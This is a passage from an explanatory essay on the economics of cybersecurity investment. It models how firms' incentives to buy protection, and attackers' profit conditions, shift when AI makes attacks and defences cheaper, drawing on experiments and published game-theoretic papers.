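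The players seem to have responded to luck more than to each other. An unprotected player who had just suffered a loss was about 9 percentage points more likely to buy protection in the next round. Shafran found no detectable effect from whether protection would have been the best choice in the previous round, or from the players' attitudes to risk, which he measured separately. He then made protection free and raised the chance of a loss with protection to keep average payoffs the same. Groups reached an equilibrium in 10% of these rounds, and the rate fell back to 4% when the original game returned. Part of the difficulty was therefore deciding whether to pay for a lower risk, as well as guessing what others would do.

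Shafran also ran a version in which two of the seven places had free protection, to see whether this would lead the other five players to buy it. The share of those five who bought protection rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against tipping, because at least three of the five still had to invest before protection was worth buying for the rest. The full tipping set therefore had five members, not two.

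*Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, reports a small pilot study in which players likewise experimented with their choices and rarely converged.

Uncertainty about losses makes cooperation harder even between two people. In *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2007) had 520 people play games in which not investing was always the better choice for the individual. Each person played ten rounds with the same partner. Players invested 57% of the time when losses were certain. When losses depended on chance but had similar averages, they invested 31% of the time if they could see their partner's choice and 35% if they had to infer it. Investment was lowest when losses were least likely. Players invested in about a quarter of choices when a single unprotected player created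 a 20% risk, and in about 41% when the risk was 60%. Serious breaches are rarer than that for most firms, so a firm may go years without protection and see nothing go wrong.

These players were mostly students, and those in Shafran's study played for pennies. Firms have larger stakes and more time to think, and some have staff to do this calculation. Still, the results are a reason to treat the thresholds as a measure of each firm's incentive rather than a forecast of what the group will do.

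Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, found that groups very often failed to coordinate when everyone chose at once. Groups did better when players could choose when to move and, according to Kunreuther and colleagues, saw each decision as soon as it was made. Hess and colleagues also saw more joint investment when players could prevent the largest single threat they faced by investing themselves. The ten firms meet that condition, since each faces a 10% risk of a direct hit and only a 2.2% risk from any one of the others. Five firms that want to tip the rest should therefore announce their investment, and prove it, before the others decide.

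## Adding an attacker who weighs costs

In the baseline, an unprotected firm's chance of a direct hit, p, is 10% whatever anyone else does. An attacker who wants money attacks only when it is profitable. With such an attacker, p is the chance that someone launches an attack multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. The chance of a launch depends on the attacker's costs and likely takings, and on how well other firms protect themselves.

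### When a mass attack pays

Suppose an attacker tries the same attack on N targets. Finding the flaw and writing the exploit costs a fixed amount F, and each target costs a further t. The attack succeeds against an average share r of the targets and earns G from each success. It makes a profit if r × N × G is greater than F + t × N, which means that

r > (t + F/N)/G

The figures below are illustrative. They take N = 10,000 targets and a gain of 2,000 per success, and then cut both costs tenfold.

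| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per target (t) | 20 | 2 |
| Fixed cost (F) | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Fixed cost per target (F/N) | 10 | 1 |
| Success rate needed to break even | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Profit if 1% of attempts succeed | −100,000 | 170,000 |

If 1% of attempts succeed, the population is safe in the first column, because the campaign costs 300,000 and its 100 victims bring in only 200,000. In the second column the same population is worth attacking, although nobody's security has changed.

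Suppose the campaign breaks into 10% of the unprotected firms it tries, as in the baseline, and none of the protected ones. A 1% success rate then means that 1,000 of the 10,000 firms are unprotected. At the old costs, the campaign pays only if more than 15% of firms are unprotected, so the unprotected firms face no risk. At the new costs, it pays if more than 1.5% are unprotected, so an unprotected firm's risk rises from zero to 10%.

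*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives the same condition from the defenders' side. An attack becomes unprofitable once the chance of blocking it exceeds 1 minus the ratio of its cost to its gain. In the example, defenders had to block 98.5% of attempts on average before attack costs fell, and 99.85% afterward.

A defender who knows this can spend just enough to deter the attacker. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who moves first and an attacker who responds. When attacks are expensive, existing defences deter the attacker and the defender buys nothing more. As attacks get cheaper, the defender spends more on finding its own flaws, but that spending falls again when attacks are cheapest. Faster repair also helps, because an attacker has less reason to invest in a break-in that will not last.

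The gain G is only what the attacker keeps. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley describe two things that reduce it. First, a bank may stop the fraud even after the attacker has the password, and if it stops half of all thefts, the break-even success rate doubles. Second, attackers who use the same trick get into the same accounts and have to share what is there. At the old costs, not even one attacker could make a profit, but at the new costs the 10,000 firms yield 200,000 and a campaign costs 30,000, so six attackers could share the takings and all make a profit.

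Some evidence supports the fixed cost. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams reason that if exploits are expensive to develop, mass attackers will use only one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Data on two million attack signatures, the patterns that security software uses to recognise attacks, matched all three predictions.

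The profit condition does not cover every attacker. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe the 2017 WannaCry attack, which US prosecutors blamed on North Korea. The attack caused more than $4 billion in losses but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom, so a forecast based on profit would have missed it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* treats a state that wants the ability to disrupt the financial system as almost indifferent to cost. Raising the cost of attacks would then deter ordinary criminals but not the attacker who could do the most damage. Past attacks were mostly criminal, so they are a poor guide to what such a state would do. An analyst should use the condition for crime and estimate the risk from states separately.

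### Why most people go unharmed

Florêncio and Herley wanted to explain why far fewer than 20% of users get robbed, even though about 20% base a password on a pet's name or a significant date. They attribute this to the profit condition, because an attacker cannot tell who is weak without paying to attack. They suppose, for example, that 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, that 1% have a dog whose name a program could find online, and that 1% have a bank username that a program could find. An attacker then gets into one account per million people tried. If the account holds $100, each attempt is worth a hundredth of a cent, and less if other attackers try the same thing.

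Florêncio and Herley therefore conclude that diversity matters more than strength, and that everyone can safely be careless as long as they are careless in different ways. In the profit condition, a weakness that few people share lowers r if the attacker tries everyone. If the attacker can find the few who share it, it lowers N instead, which spreads the fixed cost over fewer targets.

A scalable attack is one whose total cost hardly rises with the number of targets. Florêncio and Herley suggest that an attacker might send spam to 350 million people for $100 but could not reach 3.5 million for $1. Targeted attacks take effort for each victim, so t is large and adding targets does not spread the cost. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) argues that the targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and so has to pick victims of well above average value,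 which rules out most people. He notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth.

Finding the valuable victims is also hard. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* treats it as a problem of diagnosis. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must succeed, the attacker needs a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among good targets than among everyone else. A positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common among women with cancer than among women without it. If 90% of the people flagged by a set of signs are good targets when one person in 100 is a good target, Herley calculates that only 0.09% are when one in 100,000 is. He uses an approximation that breaks down at high probabilities. The exact formula gives 0.9%, which is still nearly useless to the attacker.

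Attack automation changes this by cutting the cost per victim. At a gain of 2,000, a personally researched attack that takes 1,000 worth of labour per victim must succeed more than half the time to be profitable. If an AI system can do the research for 10, the attack only has to succeed more than once in 200 attempts. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) write that attackers have had to choose between a crude attack on millions of people and a careful attack on one bank. They expect language models to make careful attacks on large numbers of people possible. One of their examples is malware that reads a victim's messages and works out what that person would pay most to keep private.

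In their model, an attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. This explains why attackers have mostly left unpopular software alone. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. In the example above, suppose 2% of attempts succeed, so each attempt earns 40 on average. At the old costs, an attacker makes a profit of 20 per target and needs 5,000 targets to recover the fixed cost. At the new costs, the profit is 38 per target and the attacker needs about 260. The fixed cost and the cost per target both fell tenfold, but the smallest group worth attacking became 19 times smaller. Firms that relied on having unusual software therefore lose much of their protection.

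### Free-riding on the threshold

Keeping a population below the break-even success rate is a public good, because when no attacker finds the attack worth launching, unprotected firms are as safe as protected ones. In the example of 10,000 firms at the old costs, with protection priced at 90, a loss of 1,000 and no contagion, there is no campaign if only 14% of firms are unprotected. Any protected firm could then save 90 by dropping its protection. Once more than 15% are unprotected, the campaign is profitable, each unprotected firm expects to lose 100, and protection is worth buying again.

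The unprotected share therefore settles around 15%. In equilibrium the campaign runs 90% of the time, so an unprotected firm's expected loss is exactly 90 and firms are indifferent between protecting themselves and not. Every firm has an expected cost of 90, the same as if all 10,000 had protected themselves. If the firms could together hold the unprotected share just under 15%, there would be no attacks and they would pay an average of about 77 each, but free-riding eliminates that saving. At the new costs they would have to hold the share under 1.5%, and even perfect cooperation would save an average of little more than 1 per firm.

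Murphy and Stone call the firms most likely to be relying on this arrangement "trailing-edge organizations". These firms depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to patch. A British government survey they cite found that 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. There have always been more vulnerable firms than skilled attackers, and Murphy and Stone think many of these firms have judged, with some reason, that nobody will bother to attack them.

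Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this in three ways. Attackers can leave an AI system to run the attack, people without training can launch one, and investigators will find it harder to trace who did it. The difficulty of tracing attackers also belongs in the profit condition, because the risk of arrest is a cost. Murphy and Stone consider the objection that criminals already hold back for fear of provoking governments. They reply that restraint gets harder to coordinate as attackers multiply, and that attackers cannot predict the damage they will do. After the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021, the alleged attackers said they had not meant to cause fuel shortages.

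A firm that sees the danger may still not respond as the models assume. Years before the credit agency Equifax was breached in 2017, an audit identified eight deficiencies in its patching, and the company did not act on the recommendations. When a serious flaw was disclosed in March 2017, staff patched most systems within days but missed one old web application. Intruders got in through it and took records on about 148 million Americans. An analyst who recalculates the equilibrium after attack costs fall should expect firms like Equifax to reach it late.

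### Displacement when attackers are short of time

In the weakest-target game, only the least protected player suffers, but in Florêncio and Herley's account the least protected users often escape harm. The models differ because the attacker in the weakest-target game can see who is weak, while Florêncio and Herley's attacker can only find out by attacking. Seeing who is weak also matters more to an attacker who has time for only a few targets.

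Suppose an attacker can attack two of the ten firms each year, sees which are unprotected, and chooses among those at random. An attack on an unprotected firm succeeds half the time, a successful attack costs the firm 1,000, and there is no contagion. If nobody is protected, each firm has a 20% chance of being attacked and a 10% chance of a loss, as in the baseline, so protection is worth 100 to each firm. If one firm protects itself, the attacker chooses two of the other nine, and protection is worth 111 to each of them. Protection is worth 200 to a firm when five others are protected, and 500 when eight or nine are, because an unprotected firm is then certain to be attacked.

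At the baseline cost of 90, every firm protects itself, so the bad equilibrium is gone and the group pays 900 instead of losing 1,000. At a cost of 400, "nobody protects" and "everybody protects" are both equilibria, and in the second the group pays 4,000 to avoid losses of 1,000. No firm gains by dropping out alone, since it would save 400 but expect to lose 500. Under contagion, a firm never paid more than 100 for the same protection. Displacement can therefore also produce tipping, but into an equilibrium in which everyone spends too much.

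Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012), in *Interdependent Defense Games*, combine displacement with contagion. They add an attacker to Kunreuther and Heal's yes-or-no game. The attacker chooses one firm to attack, or none, to maximize damage minus the cost of attacking. In the version they solve completely, a firm's protection does nothing against harm that arrives through other firms.

This game has no equilibrium in which every player makes a definite choice. If the attacker were sure to attack firm 1, firm 1 would protect itself and the attacker would prefer another firm. The players therefore have to randomise, and in equilibrium nobody can gain by switching. Whatever the other firms do, a firm's best choice depends only on how likely it is to be attacked. Because there is only one attack, a firm cannot be hit both directly and through a partner in the same period. Without that overlap, which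 made protection less valuable in the baseline, the airlines' coordination problem disappears.

In one example, one of the ten firms supplies the other nine. Protection costs 90, a loss costs 1,000, and an attack on an unprotected firm harms that firm half the time. An unprotected supplier also has a 5% chance of passing the harm to each customer, while an unprotected customer has a 5% chance in total of passing it to another firm. The expected damage is 950 from attacking an unprotected supplier and 550 from attacking an unprotected customer. In equilibrium, the supplier protects itself 42% of the time, which lowers the expected damage from attacking it to 550. The customers never protect themselves. The attacker chooses the supplier 18% of the time and spreads the other 82% over the customers.

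The supplier thus spends more because it could pass harm on to others, although it cares only about its own losses. Chan and colleagues call this implicit cooperation. In the network models with random attacks, firms ignored the harm they could pass on. With an attacker who weighs costs, the firms that could pass on the most harm protect themselves because the attacker prefers them as targets.

Cheaper attacks change nothing in this example, because the attacker can make only one attack and already always makes it. The cost of attacking affects the outcome only when the attacker sometimes chooses not to attack, as happens if protection costs 40. Each firm then faces an attack 8% of the time, and 20% of the time there is no attack. Customers protect themselves 90% of the time if an attack costs 55 and 99% of the time if it costs 5.5, but the attack rate is the same in both cases.

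Chan and colleagues also ran the game on a map of 27,106 networks that make up the internet, this time with protection that blocked nearly all harm passed on by others. In the version with fixed costs and losses, about 1,000 networks, mostly poorly connected ones, faced a relatively high chance of direct attack, and no network invested. When a single attack could hit any one of so many targets, the risk to each is seldom high enough to justify protection. Limiting the attacker to one attack is reasonable for a terrorist group, but it is the first assumption that automation would remove.

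### An arms race in which defence attracts attack

So far the attacker has only chosen whom to attack. In Bono's model, the attacker also chooses how much to invest in AI, and one defender does the same. The chance of a breach is

b × h / [b × h + (1 − b) × (1 + δ × s × d)]

Here b is the chance of a breach before either side invests, d is the defender's investment and s is the breadth of signals the defender can use to spot an attack. Attacker investment raises h, which makes every attack more potent, and lowers δ, the effectiveness of each unit of defence. Bono calls the first effect amplification and the second erosion. For example, if the defender is good at detection, the attacker invests in evasion.

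Suppose b is 10% and δ × s is 4. One unit of defence lowers the chance of a breach from 10% to 2.2%. If the attacker then doubles h, the chance rises to 4.3%. If the attacker also halves δ, it rises to 6.9%, and the defender would need 4.5 units in total to get back to 2.2%.

The arms race ratio R is the effect of a little more attacker investment on the chance of a breach, divided by the effect of a little more defender investment:

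R = h′ × (1 + δ × s × d)/(h × δ × s) + |δ′| × d/δ

where h′ and δ′ are the rates at which h and δ change as the attacker invests. The first term is amplification and the second is erosion. Both grow with d, so a defender who starts with the advantage can lose it by investing. If h initially rises at a rate of 1 and δ falls at a rate equal to its own value, R is 0.25 when there is no defence to erode and 2.25 after one unit of defence. This does not mean that the defender should have stayed out, as the chance of a breach is still far lower with the defence than without it. R compares units of investment and leaves out what each unit costs.

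Most organisations have many attack surfaces, such as email, web servers and staff laptops. If the defender has to divide its capacity to process signals among them, ten surfaces raise the starting value of R from 0.25 to 2.5. If everything the defender learns on one surface can be used on the others, R stays at 0.25, and if half of it can be, R is 0.45. Bono therefore thinks that linking signals matters more than buying more defence, but he treats the degree of linking as given and does not model what it costs. Linking also does little against a compromise that arrives through a supplier's software, where it can help only once the intruder starts to act.

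Bono expects firms to overspend on private defence and provide too little shared detection, but argues for this rather than deriving it from these equations. The claim about shared detection is ordinary public-good reasoning and probably holds in most settings. Some attack campaigns are visible only to someone who can see signals from many firms, and a firm that contributes its signals receives only a small part of the benefit. The claim about private defence assumes displacement, so it depends on the attacker having to choose between targets.

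### If the attacker can afford to attack everyone

The following is inferred from the models above, and nobody has tested it on data. Protecting one firm shifts attacks onto others only if the attacker would otherwise leave some worthwhile targets alone. If the attacker in the ten-firm example can make ten attacks a year instead of two, every unprotected firm is certain to be attacked. Protection is then worth 500 to each firm whatever the others do, and protecting one firm no longer raises the risk to the rest. If protection costs 400, all ten firms buy it, spending 4,000 in total to avoid losing 5,000. They spent the same amount when the attacker could make only two attacks a year, but it was excessive then because the threat was smaller.

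The fixed cost has the opposite effect from displacement. When an attacker has plenty of capacity but must recover the cost of developing an exploit, each firm that protects itself makes the exploit slightly less worthwhile, which helps the others. Cheaper development shrinks this benefit too. If both costs fall far enough, neither effect matters much, and the firms remain connected mainly through contagion, at a higher p than before.

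Displacement could survive at whichever stage of an attack still limits how many firms the attacker can exploit. Herley points out that a stolen bank password is worth little without a money mule, a person who receives the stolen money and sends it on in a form that the bank cannot reverse. Similarly, an attacker who can break into all ten firms but has time to extort only two will choose the two most likely to pay. Good backups would then shift the ransom demand to another firm, even though they did not prevent the break-in. Whether displacement survives therefore depends on which stage limits the attacker and whether AI can do that stage as well. Carlini and colleagues' blackmail example suggests that AI can do some of the work of extortion.

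An attacker who can afford to attack every firm can also attack each one many times. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, assumes that every attempt is different and must get through several independent layers of defence. If each layer fails 43% of the time, about three more layers offset a tenfold increase in attempts. By the same arithmetic, adding three such layers at every firm would cut a success rate of 1% to 0.08%, below the new profit threshold of 0.15%.

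Lohn also considers attackers who learn from failure, so that a layer stays broken once they have beaten it. If each layer takes 20 attempts to break and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, fifteen layers keep the chance that any of 100,000 such attackers gets through below 5%. These results depend on the layers failing independently. A stolen administrator's password may let an intruder through several layers at once, and trailing-edge firms have few layers.

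## Recalculating when attacks become cheap

Cheaper attacks can lead firms to invest more in protection or less, depending on which quantity in the game automation changes most. In the ten-firm baseline, protection stops every direct hit. To allow for protection that sometimes fails, let p′ be the chance that a protected firm suffers a direct hit anyway. Investing then pays if

c < (p − p′)(L − X)

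where X is still the loss a firm expects through the others. Automation can raise p, raise X by making harm spread more easily, raise p′, or lower c. The scenarios below add these changes to the baseline, which has p = 0.1, p′ = 0, q = 0.2 and c = 90. The new values are illustrative.

| Scenario | Values changed | Worth of protection if no other firm has it | Worth if all others have it | Equilibrium | Group's total cost |
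|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 82 | 100 | All invest or none do | 900 or 2,650 |
| A: more direct hits | p = 0.2 | 163 | 200 | All invest | 900 |
| B: easier spread as well | p = 0.2, q = 0.8 | 86.5 | 200 | All invest or none do | 900 or 6,540 |
| C: protection fails as well | As B, with p′ = 0.12 | 35 | 49 | None invest | 6,540 |
| D: cheaper defence | As B, with c = 60 | 86.5 | 200 | All invest | 600 |

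### Four scenarios for the ten firms

In scenario A, automation doubles the chance of a direct hit, so protection saves a firm twice as much. Protection is now worth at least 163 to each firm and costs 90, so every firm invests whatever the others do. The bad equilibrium disappears, and the group pays 900 for protection instead of expecting to lose about 3,470 without it.

Doubling p alone may be too simple, because an unprotected firm that suffers twice as many intrusions will probably also pass on more harm. If q also doubles, to 0.4, protection is still worth at least 133 and every firm still invests. The bad equilibrium returns only when q reaches about 0.76.

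Scenario B goes past that point, with q = 0.8. Protection is now worth 86.5 to a firm when no other firm has it, slightly less than it costs, so "none invest" is an equilibrium again. The losses in that equilibrium are about seven times the cost of full protection, compared with about three times in the baseline.

Yet the group can escape more easily than before. If one firm commits to investing, protection becomes worth 95 to each of the other nine, and they all invest too. The first firm is only 3.5 worse off until they do. The tipping set has shrunk from five firms in the baseline to one, because doubling p raised the value of protection by more than the extra spread reduced it.

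This reassuring result depends on how harm spreads. With q at 0.8 and p at 0.2, an unprotected firm is four times as likely to pass harm on as to suffer a direct hit. If every firm that passes harm on also suffers it, q cannot exceed p, and the result is scenario A. But q here is the chance of harming just one other firm, and an automated intruder might attack all of a firm's partners at once. If an unprotected firm has a 20% chance of harming each of the other nine, protection is worth only 27 when no other firm has it, and the tipping set has six members. If the chance is 80% for each partner, a single unprotected firm cuts the value of protection to 40 for each of the others, and the tipping set has nine members.

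In scenario C the attacker also gets better at beating the protection. A protected firm suffers a direct hit 12% of the time, compared with 20% for an unprotected firm. Even if no harm came through other firms, protection would save only 80, so no firm buys it at a price of 90. The figures of 35 and 49 in the table rest on the assumption that protection reduces the harm a firm passes on in the same proportion as direct hits, from 0.8 to 0.48.

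The firms now face a prisoner's dilemma instead of a coordination problem. If all ten invested, their total cost would fall from about 6,540 to 5,530, but each firm would do better by dropping out. A few committed firms or a public pledge will therefore not bring in the others. An analyst who saw ten unprotected firms in each of scenarios B and C would have to estimate p′ to tell the scenarios apart.

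Scenario D returns to B and lets AI cut the cost of defence to 60. That is less than the 86.5 that protection is worth to a firm when no others invest, so every firm invests and only the good equilibrium remains. The result is the same if only one firm's cost falls to 60. That firm invests even if no others do, which raises the value of protection to 95 for the rest, so they invest at their cost of 90. But cutting the cost to 60 changes nothing in scenario C, where protection is never worth more than 49.

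Cheap defence also has to cover most of a firm's systems. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that the rising cost of running frontier AI models may prevent defenders from covering that much. If the cheap defence stops only 60% of direct hits, protection is worth 52 to a firm acting alone, so "none invest" is again an equilibrium even at a cost of 60. The defence has to stop about 70% of direct hits to remove that equilibrium.

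### Which facts decide between them

More direct hits raise the value of protection, while easier spread and less effective protection lower it. Cheaper defence lowers the price of protection without changing its value. For harm that reaches at most one other firm, the value of protection to a firm acting alone is roughly (p − p′) × L × e^(−q), so doubling p − p′ makes up for a rise in q of about 0.7. When protection costs 90 and p − p′ exceeds 0.26, all ten firms invest however large q is.

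To work out which scenario fits a real group of firms, an analyst should first estimate the gap p − p′ by comparing how often unprotected and protected firms are breached. Scenario C follows if (p − p′) × L is less than c. A rising number of attacks does not show whether the gap has changed, since p and p′ may have risen together. If protection is worth its cost, the analyst can distinguish A from B by finding out how many breaches arrive through a partner and whether one compromised firm can reach many others. An AI tool that writes patches quickly may barely reduce c, since much of the cost of patching is downtime and testing.

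### When a slightly stronger barrier stops helping

Scenario C assumed that protection fails more often. Repeated attempts alone can cause this. If each attempt independently gets through a firm's defences with chance s, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^m. A small cut in s lowers this chance by m(1 − s)^(m − 1) times the size of the cut, so that expression is the marginal value of a stronger barrier.

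| Attempts (m) | Chance of a breach if s = 1% | Marginal value | Fall in the chance of a breach if s drops to 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1 | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 63% | 37 | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.04 | Less than 0.01 points |

The marginal value of strengthening the barrier rises until m is about 1/s, or 100 attempts when s is 1%, and then falls toward zero. At 10 attempts the barrier usually holds anyway. At 1,000, at least one will almost certainly get through whether s is 1% or 0.9%. The same rise in attack volume can make one firm spend more on its barrier and another abandon it, depending on whether each starts below or above the peak.

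Only small improvements lose their value. If a firm facing 1,000 attempts cuts s from 1% to 0.01%, its chance of a breach falls from nearly 100% to under 10%. But the first reductions in s gain it almost nothing, so a moderate budget may be wasted where a large one would have worked.

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, find this all-or-nothing pattern when the attacker also chooses how many attempts to make. The defender moves first. Depending on the model's parameters, its best choice is to spend nothing, to spend some but not enough to keep the attacker away, or to spend just enough to do so, an amount the paper calls the price of deterrence.

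In the paper's main example, a breach costs the defender 10 and earns the attacker 10. An attempt succeeds 75% of the time against an undefended system, and spending z cuts that to 75% divided by (1 + z). Each attempt costs the attacker 1. The defender's best choice is to spend 6.9, which cuts the success rate to 9.5% and deters the attacker. Under the same formulas, as the cost of an attempt falls towards 0.75, the spending needed for deterrence rises to about 9.4, and the defender still pays it. At a cost of 0.70, the defender spends only 0.25. At 0.64 and below, it spends nothing and expects to lose about 9.5 of the 10 at stake.

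A firm like this has done the arithmetic correctly, though it looks negligent to an outsider. But the example leaves out the firm's neighbours, and the firm does not count the harm it would pass on to them.

### Layers, and whether they fail independently

Lohn responds to the collapse by adding barriers instead of strengthening the existing one. Because the failure rates of independent layers multiply, the number of attempts an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the firm in the table above, with s at 1% and 1,000 attempts, adding six layers like those in Lohn's example, which each fail 43% of the time, cuts the chance of a breach from near certainty to 6%.

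Adding layers is not always the best use of a fixed budget. *Defense in Depth* (2019), an earlier analysis by Lohn, weighs the number of layers against the strength of each, and in its example a modest number of medium-strength layers does best.

The calculation makes two independence assumptions, which push the result in opposite directions. The first, that attempts are independent of each other, overstates the defender's risk today. Lohn points out that worms and botnets mostly repeat one technique, so attempts against any one target tend to fail or succeed together. If an attack has a 1% chance of working, a thousand copies of it still leave the firm with a 1% risk, whereas a thousand independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. AI could change this by making every attempt different.

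Treating the layers as independent understates the risk of a breach. Suppose that an attempt that gets past the original barrier has a 5% chance of also finding a weakness that defeats every added layer, such as an administrator's password. With six added layers, the chance of a breach over 1,000 attempts is 43%, compared with 6% if the layers were independent, and no number of further layers would bring it below 39%. Finding and removing the shared weakness would reduce the risk more than any number of extra layers.

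Monitors built on AI may share weaknesses in this way. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calculate how much it helps to add AI monitors when they all run on the same model and so tend to miss the same things. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.3, their formula makes ten monitors about as good as 2.7 independent ones, and adding more can never make the group better than 3.3 independent ones. A firm that buys five security products should therefore ask whether they rely on the same model, the same login system or the same list of known attacks.

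Attackers who learn from failure weaken the argument further, because the number of attempts they need grows only in proportion to the number of layers. With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, an attacker whose attempts are independent needs about 4,600 of them on average, while one who learns fails only about 13 times before getting through. The defence then depends on catching the attacker during those failures. In Lohn's fifteen-layer example, doubling the 5% chance of detection at each attempt makes a breach almost impossible. If the chance of detection falls to 1%, about one attacker in 17 gets through unseen, and with 100,000 attackers a breach is practically certain. The chance of detection therefore matters most, and attackers try to lower it when they invest in evasion, as they do in Bono's arms race.

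### Moving money from finding flaws to fast repair

A firm that is likely to be breached whatever it does can still limit how long the breach lasts. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, by Majumdar and Chavan, models this choice for a single defender protecting an AI system. In this Stackelberg game, the defender first commits money to finding its own flaws and to repairing the system after a break-in, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. If the attacker finds the flaw first, losses mount until the system is repaired.

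The attacker gives up when the rate of discovery multiplied by the rate of repair reaches a threshold, which rises as attacks get cheaper. Spending on discovery and spending on repair can therefore substitute for each other when the aim is deterrence, but not when deterrence is unachievable. With the paper's illustrative numbers, if a unit of attack effort costs 1, the first extra unit of discovery is worth 2 to the defender and the first extra unit of repair is worth 6. If attack effort costs one-eighth as much, discovery is worth only 0.7 and repair 7.3. The attacker then searches so hard that it will probably find a way in before the defender does, but shortening a break-in still saves money.

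At that low attack cost, *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* finds that all new spending should go to repair. A defender who can buy repair faces nearly the same chance of a break-in as one who can buy only discovery (73% instead of 79%), but the expected time under compromise falls from 0.79 to 0.30 units and the defender's total cost falls from 6.6 to 4.1. When attacks cost twice as much, the defender funds both discovery and repair. These numbers are not fitted to data on real attacks, but their direction follows from the structure of the race rather than the exact values.

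Their defender has no neighbours, and adding some strengthens the case for fast recovery. Unlike protection in the ten-firm game, recovery limits the harm from both direct attacks and breaches that spread from other firms. Suppose that, with direct hits and spread as in scenario B, a firm can spend 90 on recovery that halves its loss from any breach and halves the harm it passes on. This cuts its expected loss by 327 if no other firm has it and by 234 if all the others do. Each purchase therefore slightly reduces the others' incentive to buy, which is free-riding, but the saving always exceeds the price, so every firm buys. The group's total cost falls from about 6,540 to 3,240.

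The argument applies only when losses grow with time. Faster repair limits the losses from a factory shutdown, but it cannot get back stolen medical records or reverse a completed payment.

### Fleets of AI agents in finance

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but present their own views, base their analysis on this kind of irreversible harm. They model financial firms whose AI agents run on one underlying model. An attacker can strike a single target, or harm every agent in the fleet by striking the shared model. Striking the shared model costs more and brings a greater risk of retaliation, but its payoff grows with the size of the fleet, so above some size it becomes the better target.

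With Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative numbers, that size is 36 agents for an attacker who wants money and 5 for one who wants disruption. A fleet of ten would attract the disruptor, but not the thief, to the shared model. If automation cuts the cost of both kinds of attack in the same proportion, both thresholds fall. The attacker also tries harder as the fleet grows. In the ten-firm game, p would then rise with the number of firms that use the same AI supplier, so each firm that joined would raise the risk to the rest, an externality that is absent from the baseline.

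Their underinvestment result concerns how much each firm spends on preventing irreversible harm. Harm spreads along the links between firms, can return to the firm where it started, and adds up each time it arrives. Each firm considers only the harm that its own weakness causes itself, including harm that returns through other firms. If two firms each pass on half of the harm that reaches them, every unit of harm that starts at one firm causes 1.33 units there and 0.67 at the other. Each firm considers only the 1.33 units it suffers, not the 2 units the group suffers, so it buys two-thirds as much prevention as would be best for both. The shortfall is larger for firms with more links. In a simulated network of 200 firms with an average of six outgoing links each, requiring every firm to buy the socially best amount cut expected harm by 39%.

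Nagaraj and Lee stress that the group has no better equilibrium to tip into, because each firm's best choice does not depend on what the others do. In scenarios B and D, by contrast, one firm can lead the other nine to invest in prevention. The results differ because the baseline assumes that a firm can suffer the loss only once. In the financial model, a second hit does as much damage as the first, so a partner's weakness does not reduce the value of a firm's own prevention. Where that is true, the remedy has to be a requirement or payment that applies to every firm.

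The same work argues that spending more on detection can backfire, because a calculating attacker moves to channels the firm cannot see. In one run, the share of the attacker's effort going into the undetectable channel rises from 14% to nearly 100%, and the harm there more than doubles. This result assumes that some channel stays completely invisible however much the firm spends, and that the harm there is irreversible. Where these assumptions hold, the firm should remove the dangerous ability instead of watching for its misuse, for example by setting a hard limit on the size of any trade an agent can place.

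Scenario D may bring a related problem, because AI tools that defend or run a firm's systems need access to them. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) shows that when breaches are expensive, a more capable AI can lead a firm to deploy less AI, if greater capability comes with broader access that the firm cannot contain.

### The case that AI favours defenders

Scenarios A and D end with every firm protected, and several researchers expect AI to push in that direction. Bono, Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, and Chad Heitzenrater (2025), in a paper for the RAND Corporation, argue that AI may reduce the attacker's advantage under the right conditions. Bono thinks his own model expresses the same idea when erosion is limited and defenders link their signals well.

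Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) make the most general argument. As Murphy and Stone summarise it, growing investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and AI gives attackers and defenders the same chance of finding each one. The dangerous flaws are those that attackers find and defenders miss. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, 9 are dangerous. At 50%, 25 are dangerous, but the number falls to 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%. Attackers gain nothing from a flaw that defenders have already fixed, so thorough searching by both sides favours defenders.

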